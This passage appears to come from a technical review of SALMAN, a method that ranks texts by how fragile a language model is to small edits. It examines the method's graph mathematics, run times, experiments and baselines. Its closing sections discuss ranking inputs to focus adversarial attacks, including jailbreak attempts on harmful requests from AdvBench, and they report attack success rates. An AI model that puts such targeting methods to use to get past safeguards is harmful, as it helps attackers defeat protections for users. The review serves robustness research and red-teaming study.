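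The sizes are also puzzling, because each of BERT-base's 12 heads normally produces 64 numbers per token, not 768. The layer then joins the 12 results end to end and mixes them. The formula makes sense if A holds each head's contribution after this mixing, in which case the average is the layer's usual attention output divided by 12. Even then, the formula adds up only the updates that attention makes to each token's vector. Cheng and colleagues describe v as a weighted sum of token embeddings, which would also include what the vector already contained.

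Pooling also shrinks the effect of small edits. If 50 tokens have equal weights, changing one token's vector moves the pooled vector by a fiftieth as much. Models such as GPT-2 predict the next token from the vector at the last position alone, while the pooled vector combines all positions, so a change in the predicted token may be hard to see in v.

### Which edges to remove

In SPADE, every edge has the same weight. SALMAN gives the edge between texts p and q the weight

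w(p, q) = 1 / D(p, q)

where D is the squared distance between their vectors. In electrical terms, the edge is a resistor of D ohms, so the graph records how far apart neighbours are.

To decide which edges matter, Cheng and colleagues use a statistical model of the vectors. Let X be a table with one row per text and one column for each of the m coordinates. The model treats each column as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution in which texts joined by heavy edges tend to have similar values. The best graph is the one that maximizes

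F = log det(Θ) − (1/m) Tr(XᵀΘX), with Θ = L + I/σ²

Here L is the graph Laplacian and I is the identity matrix. The small term I/σ² is needed because L alone has a determinant of zero. Apart from constants, F is the log-likelihood of the data. The log-determinant rises as the graph becomes better connected. The trace, apart from a constant, is the sum of w × D over all edges, so it penalizes links between distant texts. Cheng and colleagues drop the separate sparsity penalty found in other versions of this formula because, as they explain in their earlier work on SAGMAN, the trace already favours sparse graphs.

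With the weights above, w × D is always 1, so every edge costs the same amount, 1/m. Its benefit depends on the ratio that SAGMAN also uses for pruning,

ρ(p, q) = effective resistance between p and q / D(p, q)

This ratio is 1 if the edge is the only route between the two texts, and falls towards 0 as other routes make the edge redundant. When σ is large, removing one edge lowers the log-determinant by −log(1 − ρ), which is close to ρ when ρ is small. Removing edges with low ratios therefore lowers F the least.

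For example, suppose three texts lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with an edge between each pair. The two short edges have a resistance of 1 ohm each, and the long edge has 4 ohms. Current between the end points can flow through the long edge or through the two short ones, which total 2 ohms, so the effective resistance is (4 × 2)/(4 + 2) = 4/3 ohms. Dividing this by the long edge's own resistance of 4 ohms gives a ratio of 1/3. For each short edge, the effective resistance is (1 × 5)/(1 + 5) = 5/6 ohms, and dividing by 1 ohm gives a ratio of 5/6. The method would remove the long edge first because its ratio is lower, leaving the chain 0–1–2.

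Cheng and colleagues state as a theorem that this kind of pruning maximizes F. Their derivation supports the order in which edges are removed, but not removing many of them. Dropping an edge raises F only if its ratio is below about 1/m, which is 0.0013 for BERT-base. In any connected graph of N texts, the ratios add up to N − 1. If each text chooses 30 neighbours, there are at most 30N edges, so the average ratio is at least about 0.033, or 25 times the threshold. By the likelihood alone, a typical edge should stay. The user chooses how many edges to prune separately, through a setting called SPF.

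### What the pruned graph preserves

Spectral sparsification means replacing a graph G with a graph H that has fewer edges but nearly the same Laplacian. The guarantee is that, for every list x of one number per text,

(1 − ε) xᵀL_G x ≤ xᵀL_H x ≤ (1 + ε) xᵀL_G x

where ε is a small error. Every effective resistance in H is then between 1/(1 + ε) and 1/(1 − ε) times its value in G. DMD divides one resistance by another, so it can be wrong by a factor of up to (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.22. SALMAN's score cubes the DMD, which raises the possible error to a factor of 1.8.

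The guarantee covers only how H compares with the original nearest-neighbour graph. If that graph represents the texts badly, so will an accurate sparsification of it. If ε is small, pruning barely changes any distance, so its main benefit is speed, though it can still alter a score by changing which texts count as neighbours.

Exact resistances take too long to compute for large graphs, so Cheng and colleagues approximate them. They multiply a random vector repeatedly by the graph's adjacency matrix, make the resulting vectors perpendicular to one another, and use them in place of the Laplacian's eigenvectors. The algorithm then merges texts joined by low-resistance edges into clusters, level by level, and keeps the edges between clusters. Cheng and colleagues only sketch a proof that this procedure meets the guarantee, using standard results about a different procedure that samples edges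 at random and increases the weights of those it keeps.

Their experiments suggest that pruning causes a fairly large error in the resistances. They pruned three graphs that come with their own edges: the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. With SPF at 2, the value they used in 17 of their 20 text configurations, Cora kept 80% of its edges. The resistances before and after pruning had a correlation of 0.90, but the relative error was 35%. At the strongest setting, PolBlogs kept 37% of its edges and the relative error was 143%. A 35% error in one resistance would change the cube of the DMD by a factor of about 2.5. Errors in the input and output graphs may partly cancel, because removing an edge without reweighting the others can only increase resistances.

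### From pairs of texts to a score

SALMAN's score for text p is

score(p) = average of γ(p, q)³ + γ(p, q)⁻³ over the neighbours q of p

where γ is the DMD. The cube makes the score large when the model moves neighbours apart, and the inverse cube makes it large when the model brings them together. The lowest possible value is 2, when every DMD is 1.

In the four-point example, with the square as the input graph, the path 1–2–3–4 as the output graph and equal edge weights, the neighbouring pairs contribute these amounts:

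| Pair | DMD | DMD³ | DMD⁻³ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 4 | 64 | 0.02 | 64.02 |
| 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 | 4/3 | 2.37 | 0.42 | 2.79 |

Node 1 has neighbours 2 and 4, so its score is (2.79 + 64.02)/2 = 33.4, and node 4 gets the same. Nodes 2 and 3 each score 2.8.

This calculation uses the neighbours in the input graph. Cheng and colleagues define the neighbours as those "in G_X and G_Y", the input and output graphs, which could mean texts that are neighbours in both graphs or in at least one. If a neighbour has to appear in both, the pair 4–1 drops out because the output graph has no such edge. All four nodes then score 2.8, so the scores do not reflect the only pair of neighbours that the model separates. Counting neighbours from either graph gives 33.4 and 2.8 again. It also detects the reverse case, in which the path is the input graph and the square is the output graph. SAGMAN used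 only input neighbours and would give all four nodes the same score in that case.

Cubing brings the score closer to a worst-case measure. Suppose one text has 30 neighbours, 29 with a DMD of 1 and one with a DMD of 4, while another text has a DMD of 1.5 with all of its neighbours. The first text scores 4.1 and the second 3.7. Without cubing, the second would score higher, at 2.17 compared with 2.08.

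The balance between the two parts of the score also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every last-layer vector multiplies squared distances by 4, so it multiplies every output resistance and DMD by 4. Suppose text A has a DMD of 2 with each of its neighbours and text B has a DMD of 1/2 with each of its own. Both score 8.1. After the doubling, A's DMDs are 8 and its score is 512, while B's DMDs are 2 and its score is still 8.1, even though the texts and their neighbours are the same. Cheng and colleagues describe no step that puts the two layers on a common scale, so one part may dominate the score in practice.

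They also give a version of the score that uses eigenvectors, as SPADE does, and state that it is proportional to γ³ + γ⁻³. This claim has the same scaling problem as SPADE's cube law. It also requires the constants for the two parts to be equal, which the proof doesn't show.

The ranking also depends on k, the number of neighbours, which Cheng and colleagues set to values from 10 to 70. For GPT-2 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they used 50, 70 and 20 for three ways of editing the texts. The score doesn't use the edits, so the three values of k produce three rankings of the same texts for the same model.

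### Whether collapse is a fault

The term γ⁻³, which SPADE and SAGMAN lack, measures collapse: a model giving nearly the same output to distant inputs. Cheng and colleagues regard this as another form of poor robustness, and prove a bound that mirrors SPADE's:

smallest DMD ≥ 1 / λ_max(L_X⁺L_Y)

In the four-point example, the bound is 1 and the smallest DMD is 4/3.

However, a classifier is supposed to merge inputs. A good sentiment model should give thousands of differently worded positive reviews almost the same output. Benfenati and colleagues call a set of inputs with identical label probabilities an equivalence class, and a perturbation that stays inside one is harmless. In the extreme case, a model that returned the same vector for every text would be useless, but no perturbation could change its output. All its DMDs would be zero, so SALMAN's formula would rate every text as infinitely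 fragile.

The term could in principle catch a model that ignores a word that matters, such as one that gives the same output for "the plot makes sense" and "the plot makes no sense". But that model's output is too stable rather than too fragile. Because the term doesn't use labels, it also can't distinguish this mistake from correctly giving two positive reviews the same output. It is also poorly suited to finding such mistakes, because it is largest for texts that start far apart, and two texts that differ by one word usually start close together.

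In a model that generates text, however, two distant prompts often need different continuations, so giving them the same final vector could mean that the model has lost information. That loss would reduce accuracy, but it wouldn't by itself make either prompt sensitive to small edits.

The collapse term may still help a ranking indirectly. If a model squeezes each class into a tight cluster, its output has to change more steeply between the clusters, and texts near the gap could be fragile. In all six of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons on perturbed texts, a ranking that included collapse separated stable texts from unstable ones at least slightly better than one without it.

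### Run times

Cheng and colleagues describe the method as near-linear, meaning its run time grows only a little faster than the number of texts, N. An approximate search for neighbours takes time proportional to N log N. Pruning takes time proportional to the product of N, the average number of edges per text, and the number of vectors in the approximation. Scoring takes time proportional to the number of edges. They report total times for four datasets, including the time to run the model.

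| Dataset | Texts | Seconds | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 642.4 | 9.6 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 736.3 | 7.0 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 6,060.2 | 15.4 |

MNLI has 5.9 times as many texts as SST-2 but took 9.4 times as long to score. If time grew in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of texts, it would have taken 6.8 times as long. The gap is larger between QNLI and MNLI, where the predicted factor is 4.2 and the actual factor is 8.2. But QNLI took only 15% longer than SST-2 with 57% more texts. From RTE to MNLI, time increased by a factor of 505, growing roughly as N to the power 1.23. This is faster than N log N growth but much slower than the quadratic growth of comparing every text with every other, which would have made MNLI take about 25,000 times as long as RTE.

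These figures don't isolate the effect of N on the running time, because the datasets also differ in text length, and longer texts take longer to run through the model. Timing the method on random subsets of MNLI with the same settings would be a better test. The method is quick in absolute terms. It took an hour and 41 minutes to rank all of MNLI, and the user can reuse the ranking.

### Scores that depend on the other texts

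SALMAN needs hidden states for a whole dataset because it scores each text by comparing it with its neighbours and measures the distances between them through the rest of the graph.

Adding one text to the dataset can change the scores of other texts, even though those texts and the model's outputs for them stay the same. Suppose texts p and q are 2 units apart in both the first and last layers, and are connected only by the edge between them. The resistance is 4 ohms in both graphs, so the DMD is 1 and the pair contributes 2 to each text's average. Now add a text that is halfway between them in the first layer but 10 units from each in the last, with all three linked. In the input graph, the resistance between p and q falls to 4/3 ohms, as in the example of three texts on a line. In the output graph, the new route has a resistance of 200 ohms, so the resistance between p and q falls only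 to 3.92 ohms. The DMD rises to 2.94, and the pair's contribution to 25.5.

Dataset size also matters because, in large, well-connected graphs, effective resistance approaches 1/deg(p) + 1/deg(q), as von Luxburg and colleagues proved. How close a graph is to this limit depends partly on how the number of neighbours compares with log N, which is 11.1 for the 67,000 texts of SST-2. Cheng and colleagues used 30 neighbours for most of their models, so SALMAN may be closer to the limit than SPADE was with 10.

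In a weighted graph, a node's degree is the total weight of its edges, so it is high when the node's neighbours are close. Near the limit, DMD would therefore compare how crowded the neighbourhoods of two texts are in the two layers. Suppose p and q each have 30 neighbours, at a squared distance of 4 in the first layer and 8 in the last. Each text's degree falls from 7.5 to 3.75, so the DMD is 2 whether or not the model has moved p and q apart. The score would still reflect some local stretching, but not changes in the distance between particular pairs. Resistance may depend on more than degrees if there are bottlenecks between classes or the graph is sparse. For sparse graphs, Rupchin and Mucha model resistance as a sum of inverse degrees plus terms that depend on position. The main position term grows with the logarithm of distance, so each doubling of the distance adds only a fixed amount.

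Scoring a new text requires adding it to the dataset and updating both graphs, which can change the existing scores. Identical texts also need special handling, because the distance between them is zero and their edge would have infinite weight.

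## Tests of whether high-scoring texts are more fragile

A text gets a high SALMAN score when the model distorts the distances between it and its neighbours. That doesn't guarantee that the model will react strongly to a typo, so Cheng and colleagues tested the ranking by making random deletions, insertions and swaps in the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. They kept the number of edits (the Levenshtein distance) equal for the two groups. They then computed the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of each text before and after the edits, where 1 means no change in direction.

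| Model | SST-2, lowest scores | SST-2, highest scores | MNLI, lowest scores | MNLI, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9911 | 0.8711 | 0.9902 | 0.9410 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9992 | 0.9895 | 0.9993 | 0.9926 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9955 | 0.9404 | 0.9971 | 0.9650 |
| ALBERT | 0.9959 | 0.8279 | 0.9953 | 0.8709 |
| GPT-2 | 0.9990 | 0.9153 | 0.9993 | 0.9904 |
| LLaMA-7B-v2 | 0.9867 | 0.9160 | 0.9925 | 0.9842 |

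The high-scoring texts moved more than the low-scoring ones in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied widely. For ALBERT on SST-2, the cosine similarities correspond to turns of about 5 degrees for the low-scoring texts and 34 degrees for the high-scoring ones. For LLaMA on MNLI, the turns are 7 and 10 degrees. RoBERTa's gap in cosine similarity on MNLI is slightly narrower than LLaMA's, but its high-scoring texts turned about three times as far as its low-scoring ones.

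These figures are hard to compare across models, because a cosine of 0.99 doesn't always mean that two embeddings are close. Ethayarajh (2019, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*) found that two randomly chosen words in GPT-2's last layer have an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021, *All Bark and No Bite*) traced this effect to a few "rogue" dimensions with oversized values. Suppose two vectors share one coordinate of 10, and their remaining parts each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their cosine is 100/101, or 0.990, although they have nothing else in common. Both studies measured single words, and pooled vectors may behave differently. Cheng and colleagues don't report the average similarity between unrelated texts in each model, which would show how large a drop from 0.999 to 0.990 is.

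### Stronger edits and output probabilities

Cheng and colleagues also edited texts with spaCy, a language-processing library, and TextAttack, the library of adversarial attacks. They did this only for GPT-2 and LLaMA because of the computation involved. The high-scoring texts again moved more in all eight combinations of tool, model and dataset, with gaps in cosine similarity of 0.011 to 0.061.

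The more elaborate tools didn't always have a larger effect than simple edits. For GPT-2 on SST-2, the similarity for high-scoring texts was 0.977 with spaCy and 0.915 with simple edits. The two high-scoring groups probably contained different texts, because Cheng and colleagues built the graphs with 20 neighbours for the spaCy test and 10 for the simple edits.

The largest difference is in the output probabilities. For GPT-2 on SST-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after editing averaged 0.19 for high-scoring texts and 0.0000008 for low-scoring ones. If these are probabilities of the two labels, much of the difference could come from how confident the model was before the edit. Suppose an edit triples the odds of one label. If that label's probability was 50%, it rises to 75%, and the divergence is 0.14. If it was one in a million, it rises to three in a million,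 and the divergence is 0.0000009. The edit changes the model's raw scores by the same amount in both cases. A ranking by confidence might therefore have produced a similar result.

Cheng and colleagues also report BERTScore, which uses BERT's embeddings to measure how similar two texts are. The score was 0.9992 for the low-scoring group and 0.9965 for the high-scoring group. They don't specify which texts they compared. If they compared the original inputs with the edited ones, the high-scoring texts were edited more heavily by this measure, even though the number of edits was equal. Part of their larger movement would then be due to the heavier edits.

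### Adding the collapse term

Cheng and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see how much that part contributes. They ranked texts by their largest DMD alone, then by the sum of the largest DMD and the inverse of the smallest, which also accounts for collapse. The table shows the gap in cosine similarity between low-scoring and high-scoring texts after spaCy edits.

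| Model and dataset | Gap without collapse | Gap with collapse |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.0600 | 0.0611 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.0259 | 0.0354 |
| LLaMA, SST-2 | 0.0287 | 0.0288 |
| BERT, RTE | 0.0088 | 0.0316 |
| GPT-2, RTE | 0.0089 | 0.0255 |
| LLaMA, RTE | 0.0026 | 0.0144 |

The collapse term made almost no difference for BERT and LLaMA on SST-2. It helped much more on RTE, where the ranking without it barely separated the groups. But RTE has only about 2,500 texts, so 1% is about 25, and a few unusual ones could change the average considerably.

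The ablation also uses a different formula from SALMAN's score, which averages cubed DMDs and their inverses over all of a text's neighbours. SALMAN's score gave a gap of 0.0209 in the main results for GPT-2 on SST-2 with spaCy. Both rankings in the ablation, with and without collapse, gave wider gaps. The number of neighbours may have differed, so the simpler formulas may not be better, but the experiments give no evidence that cubing and averaging help.

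### The baselines

Cheng and colleagues compared SALMAN with two simpler rankings on GPT-2, using spaCy edits. The Euclidean ranking uses the magnitude of each text's embedding, and the Jacobian ranking uses the sensitivity of the output. In this table, a negative gap means that the supposedly robust texts moved more than the supposedly fragile ones.

| Ranking | Gap on SST-2 | Gap on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
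| Euclidean | −0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Jacobian | −0.0001 | 0.0149 |
| SALMAN | 0.0209 | 0.0265 |

On SST-2, both baselines put the groups in the wrong order, although the Jacobian gap is nearly zero. The original table omits the minus signs, so the baselines appear to order the groups correctly but weakly. On MNLI, the Jacobian ranking's gap was more than half as large as SALMAN's.

The Euclidean result helps to rule out the possibility that SALMAN simply found texts with short embeddings, which a shift of fixed size turns further than long ones. Even in reverse order, the Euclidean ranking would have a gap of only 0.0033 on SST-2, about a sixth of SALMAN's.

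Embedding magnitude can be more informative in other settings. On three benchmarks, *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) reports correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 between the magnitude of a question's input embedding and how much the model's output fluctuates. The correlations cover every question, not only the extremes.

Cheng and colleagues leave out the most obvious baselines. They explain the lack of direct comparisons by calling SALMAN "the first work to propose a per-sample NLP robustness ranking", but Raina and Gales had published their attackability detector for texts two years earlier and had compared it with model confidence. SALMAN may still be the first such score designed for both small and large language models. That doesn't explain leaving out confidence, which takes one run of the model and requires no graph.

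Weak baselines can make a score look much better than it is. In Mishra and colleagues' physics experiment, the AUROC of their hidden-state probe was 0.16 higher than that of a classifier that read the model's written reasoning, and 0.11 higher than that of one that used only the words of the prompt. The probe beat entropy by only 0.03, which was inconclusive. When both methods were scored on the same 10,000 random samples of the problems, drawn with replacement, the probe did better than entropy in only 72% of them.

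### Choosing the number of neighbours

Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they chose k, the number of neighbours, which ranged from 10 to 70 across their 20 test configurations. For GPT-2 on MNLI, each kind of edit had its own k and therefore its own ranking. A fair test would apply all three kinds of edit to one ranking.

If they chose k after seeing the results, the gaps would be too favourable. As an extreme case, suppose a useless score has an even chance of putting the two groups in the right order, and a researcher keeps the best of five independent rankings for each comparison. The score would then get all 20 comparisons right about half the time. The actual rankings are not this extreme, because those with different values of k aren't independent. Chance would also rarely produce a gap as wide as ALBERT's, so the problem matters more for small gaps, such as LLaMA's on MNLI.

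Cheng and colleagues varied k, the number of neighbours, for GPT-2 on SST-2 and concluded that the method is fairly insensitive to it. The divergence for high-scoring texts was 0.111 with 15 neighbours, 0.099 with 20 and 0.192 with 30, while for low-scoring texts it was close to zero each time. The gap between the two groups persisted, but it nearly doubled between 20 and 30 neighbours. The main divergence result of 0.19 matches the setting with 30 neighbours, the most favourable of the three. The test also doesn't show whether the same texts stay at the top when k changes, which could be checked with a rank correlation between the three sets of scores.

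Choosing k on one half of the texts and testing the ranking on the other half would remove the bias. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their work, since their AUROC of 0.760 is the best result from 28 layers. But they set their threshold for calling a problem sensitive before training any probe.

### A moved embedding and a changed answer

Most of these tests measure how far an embedding turns, but an attacker or user usually cares whether the answer changes. Suppose a classifier with two-number embeddings labels a text positive when the first number is above zero. An edit to one text moves its embedding from (1, 1) to (1, 3), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.89 and leaves the label positive. An edit to another text moves its embedding from (0.05, 1) to (−0.05, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.995 and reverses the label. A test based on cosine similarity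 would rate the first text as more fragile, even though its label stayed the same.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that real models answering questions about images could also keep the same answer even when their embeddings moved substantially. In one setting, adding text to an image lowered the average cosine similarity of the embeddings to 0.87, compared with about 0.99 for shifting the image slightly.

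Two measures of a language model's output can also differ on which kind of edit is more damaging. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, GPT-2's generated text changed more when 30% of characters were random than when 30% of tokens were (0.88 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the text with random tokens was harder for the model to predict, with an average loss of 8.6 compared with 7.2.

SALMAN's score is also closely related to the outcome used to test it, because the score uses distances between last-layer embeddings and the test measures how far the output embedding moves. A good result is evidence that where the model stretches distances between texts, the same representation is also more sensitive to edits. It is weaker evidence about whether edits change labels or generated answers.

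*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) measures fragility more directly. It pairs grade-school math problems with versions that have different character names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A problem counts as a flip if the model answers the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly. The model always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling cannot cause flips.

### Equal edits on texts of unequal length

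The same number of edits affects a short text more than a long one. Replacing one word changes 20% of a five-word review but only 4% of a 25-word one. Pooling adds to the difference because it dilutes a change in one token's vector more in a longer text.

A score that mostly picked out short texts would therefore pass the test even if the model treated every word the same. Cheng and colleagues don't report the lengths of the texts in the two groups. If BERTScore compares inputs here, the lower BERTScore of the high-scoring texts would be consistent with their being shorter, but it could also have other causes. Researchers could check by comparing texts of similar length or by using length itself as a baseline. They could also edit the same percentage of words in each text, though long texts would then receive more edits.

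### What happens between the extremes

The edit tests leave out the middle 98% of the texts. A ranking that identified the top and bottom 1% perfectly and ordered the rest at random would do very well in these tests, but its Kendall's τ with the true order would be only about 0.04, because 96% of all pairs consist of two texts from the middle.

This matters a great deal for training, where SALMAN's scores set the weight of every example, though it may not matter to someone who wants a short list of texts to attack. Cheng and colleagues do report results for the whole ranking in one experiment, which measured jailbreak success in each tenth of a dataset.

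### Rival scores from 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of SALMAN's results. Newer work offers other ways to score inputs, but these scores have not been fully tested either.

*Beyond Confidence* gives a formula for its limit on shifts in the final hidden state, the Token Constraint Bound:

δ = ε / √( Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖² )

Here ε is the largest acceptable change in the next-token probabilities, oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its weight vector, and μ is the probability-weighted average of all the weight vectors. A larger δ is supposed to mean a more stable prediction.

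The formula can give a high score to a prediction that is about to change. If n tokens are equally likely and their weight vectors are all at distance r from the average, then δ = ε√n / r. A tie between 100 tokens therefore looks about seven times as stable as a tie between two, although the slightest change could alter the top token in either case. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the bound had a correlation of +0.62 with the margin across 360 prompts on which the model was confident, but −0.40 across 309 varied prompts, so the two would tend to rank varied prompts in opposite orders.

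The same paper uses the bound to improve prompts. On ambiguous questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rewritten prompts reduced the loss of accuracy under perturbation from 30% to 10%. But the researchers chose the rewrites for accuracy as well as for a high bound, so the result doesn't establish that the bound can predict which questions the model will answer differently after a perturbation.

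*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tests another internal measure, which is how much a model's hidden states change when a small disturbance is added inside the model. Questions that the models had answered wrongly with high confidence were not unusually sensitive. Prompting the models to be self-critical lowered the average sensitivity at every depth in all three models tested. A fragility score based on hidden states may therefore depend on the instructions around a text as well as on the text itself.

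### A fuller test

The best test to copy comes from image classification. Ngnawé and colleagues computed Kendall's τ over all 10,000 images in a test set and measured how well the margin identified images whose predicted class an attack could change within a fixed distance. They reported AUROC and the share of robust images that are wrongly flagged when the cut-off is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

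A score can do well on τ and AUROC but poorly on the extra measure. For one classifier, τ was 0.43 and the AUROC was 0.83, but catching 95% of the fragile images meant also flagging 83% of the robust ones. The small network that Ngnawé and colleagues trained on the classifier's embeddings reduced that 83% to 33%.

A similar test could be run on text. Raina and Gales recorded minimum perturbation sizes for 872 SST-2 reviews on three models, so a researcher could compute SALMAN scores for the same reviews and models and compare the two rankings. With 872 reviews, a τ above about 0.045 would be distinguishable from zero. Reviews whose predicted label TextFooler failed to change have no exact minimum, so they would have to tie for last place in the ranking by perturbation size.

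The researcher should test confidence, text length and the gradient of the margin in the same way, on the same reviews and with all settings fixed in advance. The researcher should then repeat the tests with a second attack, because TextFooler's minimum depends on its synonym rules. Human judges should check a sample of the successful rewrites to see whether they kept the original meaning.

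## Spending an attack budget on the most fragile inputs

Attacks are slow because they search for a change that works. TextFooler, for example, can run the model hundreds of times on a single review, so attacking every input in a dataset may take too much computation. A ranking can help someone choose which inputs to attack, even if it orders most of them badly, as long as the attack succeeds more often at the top of the list than elsewhere.

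### What a ranking saves

Suppose an attack would succeed on 100 of the 1,000 inputs in a dataset. A fragility score places 30 of those 100 in its top tenth, so the attack would succeed on 30% of the top tenth and about 8% (70 out of 900) of the rest. If the score orders the other 900 no better than chance, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Inputs attacked | Failures found in ranked order | Failures found in random order |
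|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 300 | 46 | 30 |
| 500 | 61 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Attacking the most fragile inputs first triples the number of failures found in the first 100 attacks, but the advantage shrinks with further attacks and disappears when every input is attacked.

Computing the ranking also takes model runs. Finding 30 failures takes 100 attacks in ranked order and about 300 in random order, so the ranking saves about 200 attacks. If each attack takes 1,000 model runs, that is about 200,000 runs, or 200 for each input in the dataset. SALMAN runs the model once per input, for a total of 1,000 runs, the same as a single attack. RoMA uses up to 1,000 runs per input, so ranking with it could take as many runs as attacking the whole dataset, which would find all 100 failures.

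The saving is larger if successful attacks stop early. Suppose a successful attack takes 200 runs and an unsuccessful one uses its full limit of 1,000. The first 100 attacks in ranked order then take 76,000 runs, or about 2,500 per failure found. In random order they take 92,000 runs, or 9,200 per failure.

### An early case with images

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can see an image classifier's scores and wants to fool it on as many images from a pool as possible, using few queries. The number of queries needed varied widely between images, and a ranking can save many queries only when it does. On ImageNet, among the images that needed a full search, the easiest tenth took 1,522 queries each on average, compared with 14,828 for the whole pool.

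Their method has two stages. In the first, the attacker uses other classifiers to alter every image, then tries each altered image once on the target, starting with those that fooled the most other classifiers in the fewest steps. If too few succeed, the attacker moves to the second stage, a full search on the remaining images, starting with those for which the target's scores show the smallest lead to overcome. For an attack that seeks any wrong label, this lead is the margin.

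Suya and colleagues also tested the second ranking alone, starting from unaltered images. The table compares both versions with random order and with the best possible order, which attackers could use only if they knew in advance how many queries each image would take.

| Target and goal | Ranking | Queries, best order | Queries, ranked | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 1,000 images | Two stages | 10 | 20 | 24,054 |
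| CIFAR-10, 10 of 1,000 images | Lead alone | 34 | 1,070 | 25,005 |
| ImageNet, 10 of 100 images | Two stages | 34,949 | 78,844 | 285,855 |
| ImageNet, 1 of 100 images | Lead alone | 7,492 | 32,490 | 22,178 |
| ImageNet, 10 of 100 images | Lead alone | 114,832 | 257,594 | 421,365 |

Most of the drop from 24,054 queries to 20 comes from trying every prepared image once before starting a longer search on any of them, rather than from the ranking. In the random baseline, the attacker finished the query-intensive search on each image before moving to the next. When the attacker instead tried each prepared image once, in random order, ten successes took about 101 queries. Ranking the images reduced this to 20.

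Ranking by the lead alone also worked well on CIFAR-10. The ranking itself probably used about 1,000 of the 1,070 queries, one to read the scores for each image. On ImageNet, finding the first success took longer with this ranking than in random order, but reaching the tenth took 39% fewer queries. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet classifiers fit natural photographs so closely that their scores on unaltered images are a poor guide to which images are easiest to attack.

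Adversarial training may also explain the difference, since only the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained that way. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the margin tracks minimum perturbation size well in most adversarially trained classifiers. But the attacks also had different goals, since any wrong label counted as success on CIFAR-10 and only a particular one did on ImageNet.

### Choosing images for CLEVER

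In *SPADE*, Cheng and colleagues used their ranking to choose images for CLEVER, which uses sampled gradients to estimate a safe distance around each image. With ten labels, each image has nine rival labels and needs 9 × 512,000 gradients, or about 4.6 million. Ranking a test set of 10,000 images takes 10,000 runs of the classifier, which adds almost nothing to the total computation.

They computed CLEVER scores for the ten highest-ranked images and for random images from the same test sets. If the ranking finds fragile images, the highest-ranked images should have lower scores than the random ones. The table gives the scores as straight-line distances.

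| Network | Top-ranked, 10 neighbours | Top-ranked, 20 neighbours | 10 random images | 100 random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.317 | 0.590 | 0.698 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, seven-layer | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, seven-layer, distilled | 0.408 | 0.451 | 0.874 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 0.049 | 0.075 | 162.35 | 68.544 |
| MNIST, small, adversarial training | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.332 | 0.431 |
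| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.312 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer | 0.141 | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer, distilled | 0.310 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.130 |

The selection worked for four of the five MNIST networks, where the top-ranked images had CLEVER scores at most about half as high as those of random images. For the fifth, the result depended on the number of neighbours. The selection did not clearly work for any CIFAR-10 network. For the seven-layer one, the selected images scored higher than both random samples with either number of neighbours, so they were safer than average by this measure.

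Cheng and colleagues highlight that the selected images scored over 3,000 times lower than ten random ones on the small MNIST network with ordinary training. But the random scores can't be real distances. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if each pixel value ranges from 0 to 1, no two images can be more than √784 = 28 apart. The average scores of 68 and 162 for the random images suggest that CLEVER failed on some of them, perhaps because the sampled gradients were close to zero, as in Goodfellow's counterexample. The ranking may have avoided these images, which is useful, but the factor of 3,000 doesn't measure how much more fragile the selected images were.

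### SALMAN and harmful requests

In *SALMAN*, Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to jailbreaks. They ranked the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and ran two published automated attacks on the top 1% and on a random 1%. They report that the attacks succeeded more often on the top 1% and took fewer steps.

Each group contained 1% of the 520 requests, or about five. If an attack succeeds on three out of five, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from 15% to 95%. If it succeeds on four requests in one group and one in the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap would have to be at least four requests to pass the usual 5% significance test. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one takes about 95 requests per group, nearly a fifth of the dataset.

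For one of the attacks, the success rates on the top 1% were 60% for GPT-2, 56% for Llama 2 7B and 48% for Llama 3 8B, using rankings computed on each model itself. Rankings computed on a proxy model gave similar rates. One try on each of five requests can only produce multiples of 20%, so 56% and 48% must come from repeated tries. Five tries per request would fit, with 15, 14 and 12 successes out of 25.

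Repeated tries add less information than new requests, because tries on the same request tend to have the same result. If ρ is the correlation between them, 25 tries on five requests are worth about

25 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent tries. That is 25 if ρ is 0, about 8 if it is 0.5, and only 5 if each request always succeeds or always fails.

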